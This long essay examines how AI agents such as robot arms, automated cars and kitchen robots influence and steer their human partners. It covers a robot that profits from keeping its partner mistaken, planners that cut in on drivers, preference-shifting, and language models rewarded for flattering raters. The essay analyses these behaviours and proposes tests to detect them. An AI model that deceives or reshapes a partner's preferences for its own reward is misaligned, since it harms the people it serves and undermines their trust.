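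A more suspicious person, who allows that the robot may be trying to mislead her, would not be fooled in that case, and the robot would carry all four plates. But suspicion protects her only if she already knows something about the robot. If she began with very little idea of its costs, she too would end up carrying two plates.

Misleading a partner can also benefit both sides. In simulations by Losey and Sadigh, a person and a robot pushed a table towards a goal, and the robot first pulled it the wrong way. The simulated person concluded that saving effort was a high priority for the robot, and took over. Both did better overall as a result.

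Losey and Sadigh then asked ten volunteers to balance a pole on a moving cart while a virtual robot also applied forces. One robot helped constantly. The other had the same goal of keeping the pole upright, but the researchers also rewarded it for getting people involved, and it began by pushing the pole off balance. People did more of the work with this robot, but the pole stayed upright for less time. They felt they understood both robots about equally well (5.05 and 5.45 on a seven-point scale), yet they tended to think the second wasn't trying to keep the pole upright, when it was trying to do that as well as involve them.

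### Who needs the partner to stay mistaken?

The robot arm and the plate robot both rely on their partner taking what she sees as straightforward evidence. They differ in how their expected reward would change if she suddenly learned the truth. The arm would lose nothing, because her internal model would be correct and the arm could stop altering her commands. The plate robot's expected reward would fall from 2.8 to 2.4, because she would no longer carry plates for it. A developer can check this by rerunning the planner with the partner's internal model set to the truth.

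This also explains why the arm's exaggeration can be temporary. The arm does better if it stops exaggerating once she understands it, whereas the plate robot does better if she stays mistaken for as long as there are plates to carry. If a developer changed the arm's objective to reward how often people asked for its help, the arm might also do better by keeping them mistaken.

The partner can't run this check herself, and her impressions are a poor substitute for it. The people the arm taught improved without feeling that they understood it better, and the volunteers with the pole felt that they understood the robot even though they had misjudged its goal.

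An agent that would lose reward if its partner learned the truth isn't necessarily harming her. The robot that pulled the table the wrong way would fail this test, and the rehabilitation display might too, since a patient who knew her real force might press less hard. Failing the test shows only that the agent's success depends on its partner not learning something. Its influence then can't be defended as teaching, so someone would have to show that it benefits her and that an honest method wouldn't have worked. Losey and Sadigh suggest that robots like theirs could help in rehabilitation, where patients often come to rely too much on assistance. But they compared the robot that unbalanced the pole only with one that helped at every step. A robot that waited a few seconds before helping might have got people just as involved, without giving them a false idea of its goal.

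## Whose interests the change serves, tested on driving

An agent that relies on its partner's mistake may still leave her better off, as the robot that pulled the table the wrong way did. An agent can also work against its partner without misleading her, as a car does when it cuts in front of her. Driving is a useful test of whose interests an agent serves, because everyone on the road wants something slightly different and engineers have written formulas for how much weight a car should give to other road users' interests.

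### Three ways of being better off

A partner gains *by her own lights* if the change gets her more of what she already wanted. She must have wanted it before the change, because otherwise an agent could meet this standard by changing what she wants. She gains *by an outside standard* if the change improves something other people have chosen to measure, such as her health or her risk of a crash. The weakest condition, *no loss*, is that the group gains and she ends up no worse off.

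Leaving a pupil no worse off is too weak a standard, because people hire a piano teacher to play better. We owe a stranger on the road less than we owe a pupil. She didn't go out to learn from a taxi, so it would be odd to demand that the taxi improve her journey, but she can reasonably object if it makes her journey worse.

Engineers usually have to rely on an outside standard for what the driver behind a car wants, since the car can't ask her. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) assumes that she wants to travel at the speed limit, and penalizes the car by the square of the difference between the limit and her speed. This is sensible for most commuters, but a driver who is happy doing 50 in a 60 zone because she has a cake on the back seat counts as inconvenienced, and the car would score better if she sped up.

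### How a team score hides a loss

A human partner can end up worse off even when the reward she shares with the agent rises. In one of Hong and colleagues' kitchens, a soup counted double if the human delivered it. Suppose this were a real kitchen, and the human cook and the agent's owner split the takings equally. A soup that she delivers earns 40 instead of 20, so each share rises from 10 to 20. If the extra carrying is as bad for her as losing 12, she is 2 worse off and the owner is 10 better off.

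*Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) proposes that automated cars should influence human drivers in ways that raise the group's total utility. If one driver brakes hard so that five others save time, the total may rise even though she is worse off.

Listing each person's gains and losses separately would show this, but some benefits are hard to divide. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) points out that avoiding a collision benefits both cars, so a model that sorts rewards into "mine" and "hers" has no obvious way to classify it. The seconds she loses and the braking she has to do clearly count as hers.

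### Removing one gain at a time

A developer can find out whose interests the steering serves by rerunning the planner twice, once with the operator's gain from the change removed and once with the partner's gain removed. The other party's gain stays the same in each run.

| Without the operator's gain | Without the partner's gain | What drives the steering |
|---|---|---|
| still steers | stops | her gain |
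| stops | still steers | the operator's gain |
| still steers | still steers | either gain is enough, or a third party's gain is |
| stops | stops | both gains together |

The developer has to remove the human partner's gain from the agent's objective but keep it in the prediction of her behaviour. Otherwise the simulated partner may stop responding, and the agent will stop steering simply because steering no longer works.

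Removing the partner's gain is a more informative test than removing the operator's. It isn't much of a criticism of an agent that it stops steering when its operator no longer gains. A bus driver stops driving when the company stops paying him, and his passengers have no complaint about his motives. They would be right to worry if he would just as happily take them somewhere they didn't want to go. Even in the version of the route game where the partner happens to profit from B, the agent would still insist on B if that profit were removed.

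### A car that counts on her braking

In 2016, most planners for automated cars predicted where other drivers would go and kept out of their way. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues instead had the car plan around how a driver would react to it. Their method, which Sadigh describes in detail in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), has five steps.

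1. Researchers record people driving in a simulator and fit a reward function that makes their driving look roughly optimal. It gives weight to things like keeping up speed and avoiding collisions.
2. The car considers a plan for the next few moments, such as moving into the human driver's lane, and computes which response would earn her the most under that reward function.
3. It scores the outcome, including her response, with its own reward function.
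4. It calculates how her response would change if the plan were slightly different, and adjusts the plan to raise its own reward.
5. It carries out only the first moment of the best plan it has found, looks at what she has actually done, and starts again.

The fourth step is where the car learns that it can use her. If u is the car's plan, h is her predicted response and R is the car's reward, then

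dR/du = ∂R/∂u + (∂R/∂h) × (dh/du)

The first term is the car's direct gain from changing its plan, and the second is its gain from her response. A planner that treats her as a moving obstacle sets dh/du to zero, and in an example from Sadigh and colleagues, such a car merges behind her. With the second term included, the car merges ahead of her because the model predicts that she will brake. At a four-way stop, the same calculation can make the car reverse slightly because the model predicts that she will then go first, even though nobody programmed reversing as a signal.

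The method assumes that the human driver can foresee the car's plan over a short period and responds to it without trying to influence the car in return. The car also uses the same reward function for every driver.

Ten licensed drivers tested the planner in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car's reward covered only things like speed and avoiding collisions. In the other conditions, the researchers added a reward for a specific human reaction. When they rewarded the car for slowing the driver down, it merged in front of the driver, and drivers went significantly more slowly (F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001). When they rewarded it for getting the driver to change lanes, it straddled two lanes, and drivers moved in the rewarded direction. At the junction, significantly more drivers went first when the car was rewarded for getting them to do so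 (p < 0.0001).

So the planner can get reactions from real people, though the reactions didn't match its predictions perfectly. But the researchers had explicitly asked for these reactions. The evidence for the stronger claim, that a car trying only to get somewhere quickly will start cutting people off, comes from simulated drivers.

The planner aims at what the human driver does in the next few moments, not at a lasting change, so strictly speaking this isn't steering. We can still ask whose interests it serves. The car has a detailed model of what she wants, but it uses the model only to predict her, and its own reward doesn't include hers. As long as she reacted as predicted, it would cut in or reverse at the junction whether or not she benefited. Going first at the junction may save her a few seconds, but the car would have reversed even if going first delayed her.

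Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, also let the car probe drivers, for example by inching forward at a junction to see whether it can go. The car learned more about drivers this way than by watching them. Probing is easier to defend than cutting in, since a car that detects an inattentive driver can keep away from them. But the car could also use what it learns to identify drivers who will give way.

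### Charging the car for inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, noticed that better planning was making cars more aggressive, and proposed adding a charge for the trouble they cause. The car then tries to minimise

its own cost + λ × max(0, her cost − her cost in the alternative)

where λ (lambda) sets how much courtesy counts. The car pays if it leaves her worse off than she would have been in some alternative situation, but earns nothing for leaving her better off. Sun and colleagues justify this asymmetry by the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

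The difficult part is choosing which alternative to compare the car's behavior with. They considered a road without the car, a car that does everything it can to help her, and a car that carries on as it was. (Carroll and colleagues describe work on recommender systems in which researchers likewise estimated how people's preferences would have changed without the recommender.) The choice can reverse what the car does. In one simulation, a human driver wants to turn right onto a road as the car approaches from her left. If the alternative is a car that carries on, she would have had to wait anyway, so the car goes first without penalty. With either of the other alternatives, it brakes and lets her out.

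The carry-on alternative fits this junction, where most drivers would expect the car going straight to have priority. It works badly for a car that has been behaving selfishly, because a car already blocking her lane could treat the blockage as normal and incur no penalty for continuing it.

In the other simulations, a higher λ made the car leave a larger gap when it merged, or merge behind a faster driver instead of in front. With a high enough λ, a car stuck behind an obstacle even backed up to hold off the vehicle behind it until the human driver had passed. Sun and colleagues treated that vehicle as another machine and gave its delay no weight. If a person had been in it, the car would have obstructed that person to be courteous to the other driver.

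These simulations used no human participants, so they don't show whether people would find the car courteous. Sun and colleagues also fitted the formula to 100 real lane changes on a California highway and tested it on 53 others. The version with courtesy came closer to what the drivers had done, so human drivers may be somewhat courteous. As the researchers acknowledge, an accurate description of how people drive doesn't establish how a car should drive.

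### How much a car should care

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from psychology called *social value orientation*, which describes how someone weighs rewards to herself against rewards to another person. They express it as an angle φ (phi), so that a driver maximises

cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × the other's reward

Suppose a car can save its passenger 4 seconds by merging ahead of another driver, but doing so delays that driver by 3. If waiting counts as zero, the angle determines whether the car merges or waits.

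| Orientation | φ | Value of merging ahead | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 4.95 | merges |
| Egoistic | 0° | 4 | merges |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | merges |
| Altruistic | 90° | −3 | waits |

The competitive car counts her delay as a gain. The prosocial car gives her seconds the same weight as its passenger's, as the team score does, and still cuts in because its passenger gains more time than she loses. A courteous car would also merge if λ were 1, but would wait if λ were 2. Neither the prosocial nor the courteous formula guarantees that she loses nothing unless the designer gives her losses overwhelming weight, and a car that never delayed anyone might never get off the ramp in heavy traffic.

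The car can also estimate another driver's angle by predicting how she would drive at various angles and picking the one that best fits what she does. Schwarting and colleagues tried this on 92 recorded merges. Their baseline model treated other cars as obstacles keeping to their lanes. Modeling drivers as selfish but responsive to each other reduced the prediction error by 5 percent. Replacing the assumption of selfishness with a fixed angle for each driver increased the reduction to 18 percent, and updating the angle during the merge increased it to 25 percent.

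The angle may describe how a driver is acting at a given moment more than her general character. In one of the merges, a driver looks egoistic while she blocks the other car, prosocial when she drops back to let it in, and egoistic again once she closes the gap.

Better predictions help the car avoid accidents, but they also let it identify which drivers will give way. In one simulation, a car waiting to turn left across traffic lets two egoistic drivers pass, then turns in front of an altruistic one who has slowed down. That driver offered the gap, so the car did nothing wrong by taking it. But a fleet that works this way will get most of its time savings from considerate drivers, who may eventually stop giving way.

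### What road users come to expect

The driver in Sadigh's planner never learns this, because her reward function stays the same however often the car cuts in. Real drivers do learn, as they did in simulator studies by Sagheb and colleagues and by Mun and colleagues.

Robotaxis could make this learning faster, because a commuter can easily recognise one, and what she learns from it will probably apply to the rest of the company's fleet. She learns little from each human driver who cuts in, because she probably won't recognise him again and the next driver will be different. By August 2026, Waymo was deploying driverless cars in 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

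Reports from these cities mostly cover crashes and annoyance, with only hints of what people have come to expect. An L.A. Times columnist, in *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026), remembers delighted pedestrians photographing every passing Waymo and describes residents who now complain about honking and beeping where the cars park and charge. This is one person's impression, and the complaints are more about noise than driving.

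Drivers can learn something more specific from sudden stops. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who found that automated vehicles often stop dangerously for harmless objects at the roadside. A driver who has seen this may leave more room behind a robotaxi, which is in her own interest, or she may overtake it as soon as she can, which could be worse for everyone. Schwarting and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that found human drivers had rear-ended the automated car in 57 percent of the California crashes examined. If drivers are learning to leave room, that share should fall as people in a city get used to the cars, though better software could also lower it.

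Pedestrians may learn to rely on robotaxis to stop, and someone who has watched them yield many times might step out in front of one that is too close to stop. The L.A. Times column recounts how a nine-year-old in Santa Monica ran into the street near a school, and a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked hard but still hit the child, who wasn't seriously injured. Nothing in the column suggests that the child was counting on the car to stop.

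Perhaps a car should respond to the other driver instead of always yielding or never yielding. In a virtual-reality experiment, *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared all three at intersections and found that people had better experiences with the responsive car. The experiment measured how people felt about these encounters, but not what they would do after months of them.

To separate learning from momentary reactions, researchers could film drivers' responses to robotaxis and to ordinary cars making the same move. If drivers brake equally for both, they are probably just reacting. If their responses to the two increasingly differ in the months after robotaxis arrive, they have probably learned something about robotaxis. For now, such a study of Waymo would have to exclude freeways. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California regulators banned the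 company's cars from freeways after a string of incidents, and that Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide.

### Small losses and large gains

When a robotaxi drives assertively, its passenger saves time, but the drivers around it, who never agreed to take part, lose time. Each delay is small, but a commuter who loses 3 seconds at each of four merges a day loses 50 minutes over 250 days of commuting a year.

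She may get some of this time back. A prosocial car cuts in when its passenger gains more than she loses, but it also lets her in when she gains more than its passenger loses. Over many encounters, she could gain overall by her own standards, despite losing in some. This is the best defence of maximising total benefit on the road, and it depends on the car applying the same rule in both cases. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a car could become more competitive when merging, or take its orientation from the user. Either change could undermine this defence, and a passenger who chooses the setting has a strong incentive to choose a selfish one. Cutting in is even harder to justify for an empty robotaxi, because only its operator gains. Sun and colleagues suggest making cars especially courteous when nobody is on board.

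Sometimes strangers gain far more than the driver loses. Suppose a robotaxi slows down outside a school and delays ten other drivers by five seconds each. The no-loss standard forbids this because those drivers are worse off by their own standards. Yet few people would object, because drivers have no claim to those seconds if they should have been driving slowly there anyway. The children's safety also depends directly on the traffic slowing down, and a car designed to protect them would slow down even if neither the operator nor the drivers gained anything. Cutting in to save a passenger four seconds has neither justification.

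A robotaxi's safety record justifies cutting in only if the safety gains depend on cutting in, and a car could presumably avoid crashes just as well while merging behind people. Robotaxi companies might still defend their cars by pointing to large safety gains for everyone, including strangers. According to Engadget, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that Waymo's cars had roughly 65 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, and Waymo claims a 94 percent reduction in accidents with serious injuries.

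Assertive driving may be safer for some manoeuvres. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes cars that plan around people's reactions as more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer". The safety claim is plausible for a car that would otherwise hesitate at the end of a ramp. An operator who relies on it should have to show that it holds for the manoeuvre in question, for example by raising the courtesy weight in a simulator and checking whether crashes increase.

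## Improving skills and shifting preferences

When a car cuts in, the driver behind it loses a few seconds. Her loss is fairly easy to measure because she minds it as much afterwards as she did before. It is much harder to tell whether an agent has left its partner better off when it has also changed what the partner wants.

### Skills, beliefs, subgoals and wants

Suppose someone is steering a robot arm towards a cup. With practice she steers better, which is a change in skill. She sees the gripper slip when it comes in from the side, which changes her beliefs about how to grasp the cup. She then starts bringing the arm in from above, which is a change in *subgoal*, something she aims for only as a step towards something else. She still wants the cup throughout. If she came to enjoy approaching from above for its own sake, or stopped caring about the cup, that would be a *preference shift*,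 a change in what she wants rather than in what she knows or can do.

One way to tell a new subgoal from a new preference is to remove the reason for the subgoal. She could be given a gripper that doesn't slip, and told that it doesn't. If she then goes back to a straight line, she had only changed her subgoal. If she still comes in from above, she may have come to prefer it, or she may have formed a habit.

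The distinction between improving skills and shifting preferences matters because we can check a person's skills and beliefs against an external standard. For example, Tian and colleagues could compare the commands people gave a lagging robot arm with the best commands for that arm. We have no similar standard for preferences, such as whether someone ought to enjoy Bach.

AI systems often fail to distinguish improved skills from changed preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) treat a person's *reward function* as whatever the best available learning method would infer about how she currently evaluates things. Such methods pick up mistakes and moods along with preferences. They may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer likes it. An agent that relies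 on them may record a change in its partner's preferences when she has only learned something or eaten a meal.

### A change of goal that nobody asked for

The robot arm that Tian and colleagues simulated got a person to switch to the one tray with room, although nobody had rewarded it for changing her mind. The same thing happened in a companion simulation, where she guides the arm to a cup and at first prefers a straight line. The robot knows that grasps made this way tend to fail, and that moving above the cup and then straight down works better. The reward formula shows why this happens. With the trays, the robot earned at each step, in simplified form,

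reward = −(distance from the tray with room)² − (effort)² − (command carried out − her command)²

The designers assumed that the robot had the correct goal, so the reward formula contains the right tray rather than the one she is aiming for. Her goal affects the reward only through the last term, which lowers the reward when the robot overrides her. The robot can avoid this penalty by leaving her commands unchanged, or by getting her to give the commands it would have chosen anyway.

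Suppose that correcting her gently incurs a penalty of 4 at each of ten steps and never changes her mind, for a total of 40. Pushing hard incurs a penalty of 9 a step, but she switches trays after two steps and the other eight incur none, so the total is only 18. A penalty meant to protect her commands therefore gives the planner a reason to change what she wants. The planner followed roughly this pattern with both the cup and the trays.

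With the trays, the simulated person "learns" by keeping a probability for each one being the tray she wants. She raises it when the arm moves as it would if she wanted that tray. But the arm's movement combines her own command with the robot's, so when the robot pushes the arm towards the second tray, she becomes more confident that she wants that tray. She cannot learn from what she observes that the first tray is full. A real person might well stop and wonder why the arm was pulling. The simulations therefore show what a planner will do if people learn in this way, but they give no evidence that people do.

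Tian and colleagues note in a footnote that one could also describe the person's reward as fixed and only her subgoals as changing, but that robots will often fail to represent the difference. The subgoal description seems right for the trays, since she presumably wants the object in a tray with room for it, and so the robot's influence looks fairly harmless. But the same planner would steer someone just as strongly if she really did want the first tray, perhaps because she is left-handed and has to unload it later.

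### Robots that guess what someone wants

Simulated people change their goals as readily as their programmers decide they should. Newman, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making*, tested whether a robot can change a real person's choice by starting to help before she has made it. Participants sat across from a robot arm and three bins of sweets, and could keep the one they chose. An eye tracker followed their gaze for five seconds. The arm then moved towards the bin it predicted they liked most, moved towards the one it predicted they liked least, or stayed still. After that, buttons lit up and they chose. The analysis covered 99 people, 33 in each group. (The paper reports recruiting 118 and excluding 21, which would leave 97.)

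The robot's movement didn't significantly change what people took. Participants were not significantly more likely to pick the suggested bin than the tracker predicted for people whose robot stayed still, whether the bin was their predicted favourite (p = 0.612) or their predicted least favourite (p = 0.751). They did pick the suggested bin more often when it was the predicted favourite than when it was the least favourite (p = 0.028), but we would expect that even if the robot had no influence, as long as the predictions were better than chance. The chi-squared value reported with that result, 0.242, is also far too small to give such a low p-value.

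The study could easily have missed an effect, because the researchers often didn't know what a participant had originally wanted. In an earlier trial in which the arm never moved, the predictions were right 44 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Participants' comments are better evidence that some of them reconsidered. One felt that the robot "wanted" the middle bin and wrote that they had changed their choice because of this. Another briefly thought about switching when the arm stopped in front of the right sweet, but decided that staying put would make the robot's job easier. Newman and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which robots moving around a room got 68 percent of 15 people to change course, though the effect weakened as people got used to them.

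Even a clear switch wouldn't have shown that participants' preferences had shifted. The researchers had deliberately picked unfamiliar sweets, so participants may not have had much of a preference to begin with. Someone who takes the nearest bin to save the robot trouble hasn't changed her taste in sweets. Others chose a bin just to see whether the arm could reach it. To detect a change in taste, the researchers would have had to invite people back and offer them the same sweets without the robot.

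### The same change as a gain and a loss

Suppose a woman and a kitchen robot cook dinner together every evening, using one of two routines. Routine X is quicker, and routine Y makes better food.

| | Speed | Quality | Score with weights 0.7 on speed, 0.3 on quality | Score with weights 0.3 on speed, 0.7 on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Y | 5 | 10 | 6.5 | 8.5 |

At first she cares mostly about speed and prefers X. After some months with the robot, her weights have reversed and she prefers Y. Moving from X to Y loses her 1.7 points a night by her earlier weights and gains her 2.7 by her later ones. Her calculations are correct both times, and learning more about the dinners wouldn't settle which option is better.

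We can subtract one number from the other and conclude that she is 1 point better off only if a point means the same to her at both times. If she has simply become more effusive, so that each later point is worth half an earlier one, the gain shrinks to 1.35 and the change is a net loss.

Asking her every evening how satisfied she is doesn't help either. Suppose the robot earns whatever score she gives that night's dinner, and that ten evenings of Y would reverse her weights. The robot loses 17 points over those ten evenings. From then on she gives Y 8.5, where she would have given X 8.2, so the robot is ahead after another 57 evenings. It will therefore leave her preferences alone if it plans one month ahead, but change them if it plans a year ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this for a simple setting with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change.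 If the person would be more satisfied on average after the change, an agent that maximises her satisfaction at each moment will bring it about, as long as it plans far enough ahead.

Planning over shorter periods does not reliably prevent bad influence, because some bad influence is rewarded immediately. A clickbait headline gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later, and only a system that plans further ahead will take that loss into account.

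### Before or after

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an agent could use when people's preferences change. They find that each objective either leads to influence that people may not want or is so cautious that an agent following it would do nothing in many settings.

The most obvious safeguard is to judge everything by what the person wanted at the start. The kitchen robot would then stick to X, even if she had since changed her mind for good reasons of her own. In a variant of the *Overcooked* game that Carroll and colleagues describe, a player gets some enjoyment from putting onions in pots and some from delivering soups, and she comes to like whichever she does more of. Suppose she starts out caring only about deliveries, wanders to the far side of the kitchen, and could easily bring back an onion, which would raise the team's score. A robot that goes by her initial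 tastes would still block her, because one onion would give her a taste for onions and she would then make fewer deliveries.

This standard also doesn't always keep people as they are. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial ambition will push him to become a poet and then keep him one, even though he is miserable.

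People often find out what they like by trying it, so we could judge by her later preferences instead. But then the robot does best by making her easy to please. Each soup in the game needs three onions and only one delivery, so a player who loves onions has more to enjoy. The robot would therefore block the plates until she gave up and fetched onions. In the model, each onion moves her halfway from her current preferences to caring only about onions, so after three she is seven-eighths of the way there and would probably say she was enjoying herself.

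In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just arrangement if people adjust their wants to what they can get. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. On a simple utilitarian count, he then loses nothing by going without them. Elster calls this *adaptive preference formation*. If people adapted completely, any arrangement would satisfy them, so their satisfaction couldn't help us choose one. Nobody put the grapes out of the fox's reach, but in the game the robot puts the plates out of its human partner's reach and is then rewarded when she stops wanting them.

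Elster doesn't object to every attempt to fit desires to the world. A Stoic or a Buddhist may train himself to want less, knowing what he is doing and why, whereas the fox's desires change without his noticing. By the same reasoning, a player has no grounds for complaint if she sees that her teammate is better at deliveries and decides to learn to like onion duty.

Language models raise a similar worry because developers commonly train them on people's ratings of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues compare this to judging by later preferences. If a model can get a better rating by flattering the rater or sounding authoritative, this training rewards it for doing so.

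### What she would have wanted anyway

A third possibility is to judge by the preferences she would have developed without the agent. If she retires and would have stopped rushing dinner anyway, the robot can help her with Y from then on. Otherwise, it sticks to X.

We can't observe the life she would have led without the robot, so we have to estimate it. Researchers who study social media have compared a platform's recommendations with a feed in date order, with random recommendations and with no platform at all, and they disagree about which comparison is right. The same problem arises with a kitchen robot, because without it she might have cooked alone, bought a different robot or hardly cooked at all.

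Even if the estimate were perfect, the standard would still prevent the agent from aiming to improve on how she would have turned out. People's tastes can get worse on their own. She might have drifted into caring only about speed, and the robot would then have to serve that preference. Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule that forbids an agent to alter the natural course of someone's preferences at all. In most of their examples, that rule allows the agent only to do nothing.

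### What she would endorse on reflection

Perhaps we should ask what she would want if she were calm and well informed. This works well for the tray, where one fact would change her mind, but less well when nobody is missing any facts, because someone has to decide which version of her is wiser.

Carroll and colleagues show this with two stories. In the first, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI system shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and is glad to see them. In the second, Diana is tired and scrolling, and doesn't want her AI trainer to bother her, but if it nudges her to work out, she becomes energetic and is glad that it did. In both stories, being left alone scores 10 points under the original preferences and the intervention scores −100, while under the new preferences the intervention scores 100. An agent that maximises total satisfaction, judged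 at each moment by the person's current preferences, will intervene if it has at least three turns, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the 30 points it would get by leaving the person alone for three turns.

Most people would probably side with the earlier Bob and the later Diana. But the two problems are mathematically identical, so no rule based only on the numbers can give both answers. A developer can specify that the agent should serve Diana's energetic self, but that risks paternalism, which is interfering with her choices for her own good without her agreement.

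People also can't fully judge some experiences beforehand. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry of the same name, change a person in two ways. They teach her what something is like, which she couldn't have learned otherwise, and they change things such as her core preferences and life goals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the first change with durian, a fruit that people either love or despise. Hearing that it smells of dead rats doesn't tell you whether you will like it. Tasting durian changes nothing else for most people, but having a child may change a person in both ways. Before she has a child, a woman can't tell what it will be like or what she will then care about, so she can't say what she would want if she knew.

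Few agents will change anyone as much as having a child does. The cook can try Y for a week, but the trial will inform her only if it doesn't also change her, and ten evenings were enough to reverse her weights.

Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgment. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that a nudge might manipulate people into approving of it, and suggested that people should approve of it both before and after being nudged. Carroll and colleagues extend his condition to agents that act over many steps. They call an agent's behaviour *unambiguously desirable* if the person would rate it at least as highly as being left alone, under every set of preferences they could end up with. The table compares the results of this and the other standards.

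| Judge by | Bob and the conspiracy theories | Diana and the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | leave him alone | leave her alone |
| Later preferences | convert him | nudge her |
| Preferences without the agent | leave him alone | leave her alone |
| Agreement of all the preferences | leave him alone | leave her alone |
| A wiser self | depends on who picks the self | depends on who picks the self |

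Requiring agreement protects Bob, but Diana stays on the couch, and the cook never gets Y because her earlier self rates Y lower than X. The requirement seems a sensible default for an agent that knows little about its partner, but a person who applied it to her friends would rarely suggest anything to them.

Pettigrew's own theory of how to decide for oneself is more permissive. It uses a weighted average of the scores that a person's different selves would give each option. If the cook's earlier and later selves count equally, Y scores 7.5 and X scores 7.0. If the earlier self gets more than about 61 percent of the weight, X scores higher. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and the average makes sense only if a point is worth the same to both selves.

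### The music teacher

A woman takes up the piano at thirty to play songs from films. Her teacher gives her those, along with some Bach to train her left hand. Two years later she can follow two melodies at once, notices uneven rhythm in recordings she used to love, and mostly plays Bach. The teacher has changed her taste along with her skill, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation.

None of the standards explains why. Following her earlier preferences, or the ones she would have had without lessons, would have kept her on film songs. Her later preferences favor the Bach, but they might have favored it just as strongly if her teacher had sneered at film music until she was ashamed of it.

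Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018), which is about people trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully have, suggests part of an explanation. A pupil can suspect that there is something in Bach she can't hear, and work at hearing it, although she can't yet give the reasons a lover of Bach would give. If she is doing this, her teacher is helping her with a project of her own. Carroll and colleagues group Callard with Paul, as philosophers who see no rational basis for a decision that changes the self. But learning to love Bach doesn't have to depend on one decision. It takes hundreds of evenings, and on each one she hears a little more and can give up if she likes.

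This doesn't fully cover the woman at the piano, who never set out to love Bach. How she acquired the taste seems to matter. She likes the music because she can now hear what is going on in it, and the same ability would have let her decide that it was dull. Her teacher would still have succeeded if she had learned to play fugues well and disliked them. An app could instead slip in a few bars of Bach after every song she enjoys until she warms to it. She might end up just as fond of Bach, but she would hear no more in the music than before.

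A developer can test whether an agent chooses its actions to improve its partner's skills or to shift her preferences. The earlier test for steering held the partner's whole internal model fixed. For this one, the developer holds only the partner's preferences fixed, lets her skills and beliefs change as usual, and reruns the planner. If a piano-teaching agent still picks the same exercises, it is choosing them for what they teach the student, and any change in her taste is a side effect. The robot that blocks the plates would stop blocking them, because blocking helped only by changing what its partner enjoyed.

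The restriction can also be part of the agent's design. Carroll and colleagues, in the earlier paper on manipulation, describe systems that plan with a deliberately false model, in which the system's actions have no effect on certain things about a person, such as her tastes. Such an agent has no incentive to change her tastes, but it may still change them by accident, so someone else has to watch for that.

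Both methods require the agent's model to separate preferences from beliefs, which the tray robot's model doesn't do. It records only which tray she is probably aiming for, so it can't distinguish a preference for that tray from a failure to notice that it is full. If the model represented what she wants separately from which trays she thinks have room, the developer could hold her preferences fixed and still let the robot correct her beliefs.

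## Disclosure and consent

A developer can rerun a planner to find out whether an agent is trying to improve its partner's skills or change her tastes. The partner can't do this, so she has to rely on what others tell her. Steering seems much less troubling if she knows about it and has agreed to it. But she may know about only part of it, and the agent may do more than she agreed to.

### Four things to disclose

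The designers of the robot arm that exaggerates its lag could tell its operator four separate things.

| What they disclose | For example | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That the arm adapts | "This arm changes how it moves as you learn." | stop assuming that it always moves the same way |
| What it is trying to change | "It is trying to improve your sense of how far it drifts." | decide whether she wants this |
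| The method | "It sometimes exaggerates the drift." | object to the method, or discount what she sees |
| When it is doing so | a light that comes on during exaggerated movements | correct for those movements |

The designers can disclose any of these without the others. For example, an unexplained light would show her when the arm was intervening but not why. The first disclosure is of little use by itself, because it is equally true of an arm that teaches her and one that makes her dependent on it. She mainly needs to know the aim and who chose it to decide whether to agree, and when the arm is intervening to be able to resist.

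Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, distinguishes announcing a type of influence from making each instance of it detectable. Suppose a government tries to reduce obesity by splicing pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for anyone to notice. If it announces that it uses subliminal images, viewers know about the type of influence but still can't tell when an image is being shown. In a cafeteria that puts healthy food first, a student who pays attention can see how the food is arranged and work out why.

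Bovens thinks the cafeteria can leave its layout unexplained as long as a watchful person could detect the influence and alert others. Viewers who accept subliminal images give the government open-ended permission to influence them, since it could also insert advertisements for itself before an election. Experts with special equipment might catch this, but Bovens thinks people also want to be able to check for themselves.

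The robot arm is more like the subliminal images than the cafeteria, because even a watchful operator can't tell which part of the drift the robot added. The cafeteria also shows everyone the same layout, so one suspicious student can alert the rest. If an agent treats each partner differently, the partners lose this protection unless they compare their experiences.

### Could the designer explain it?

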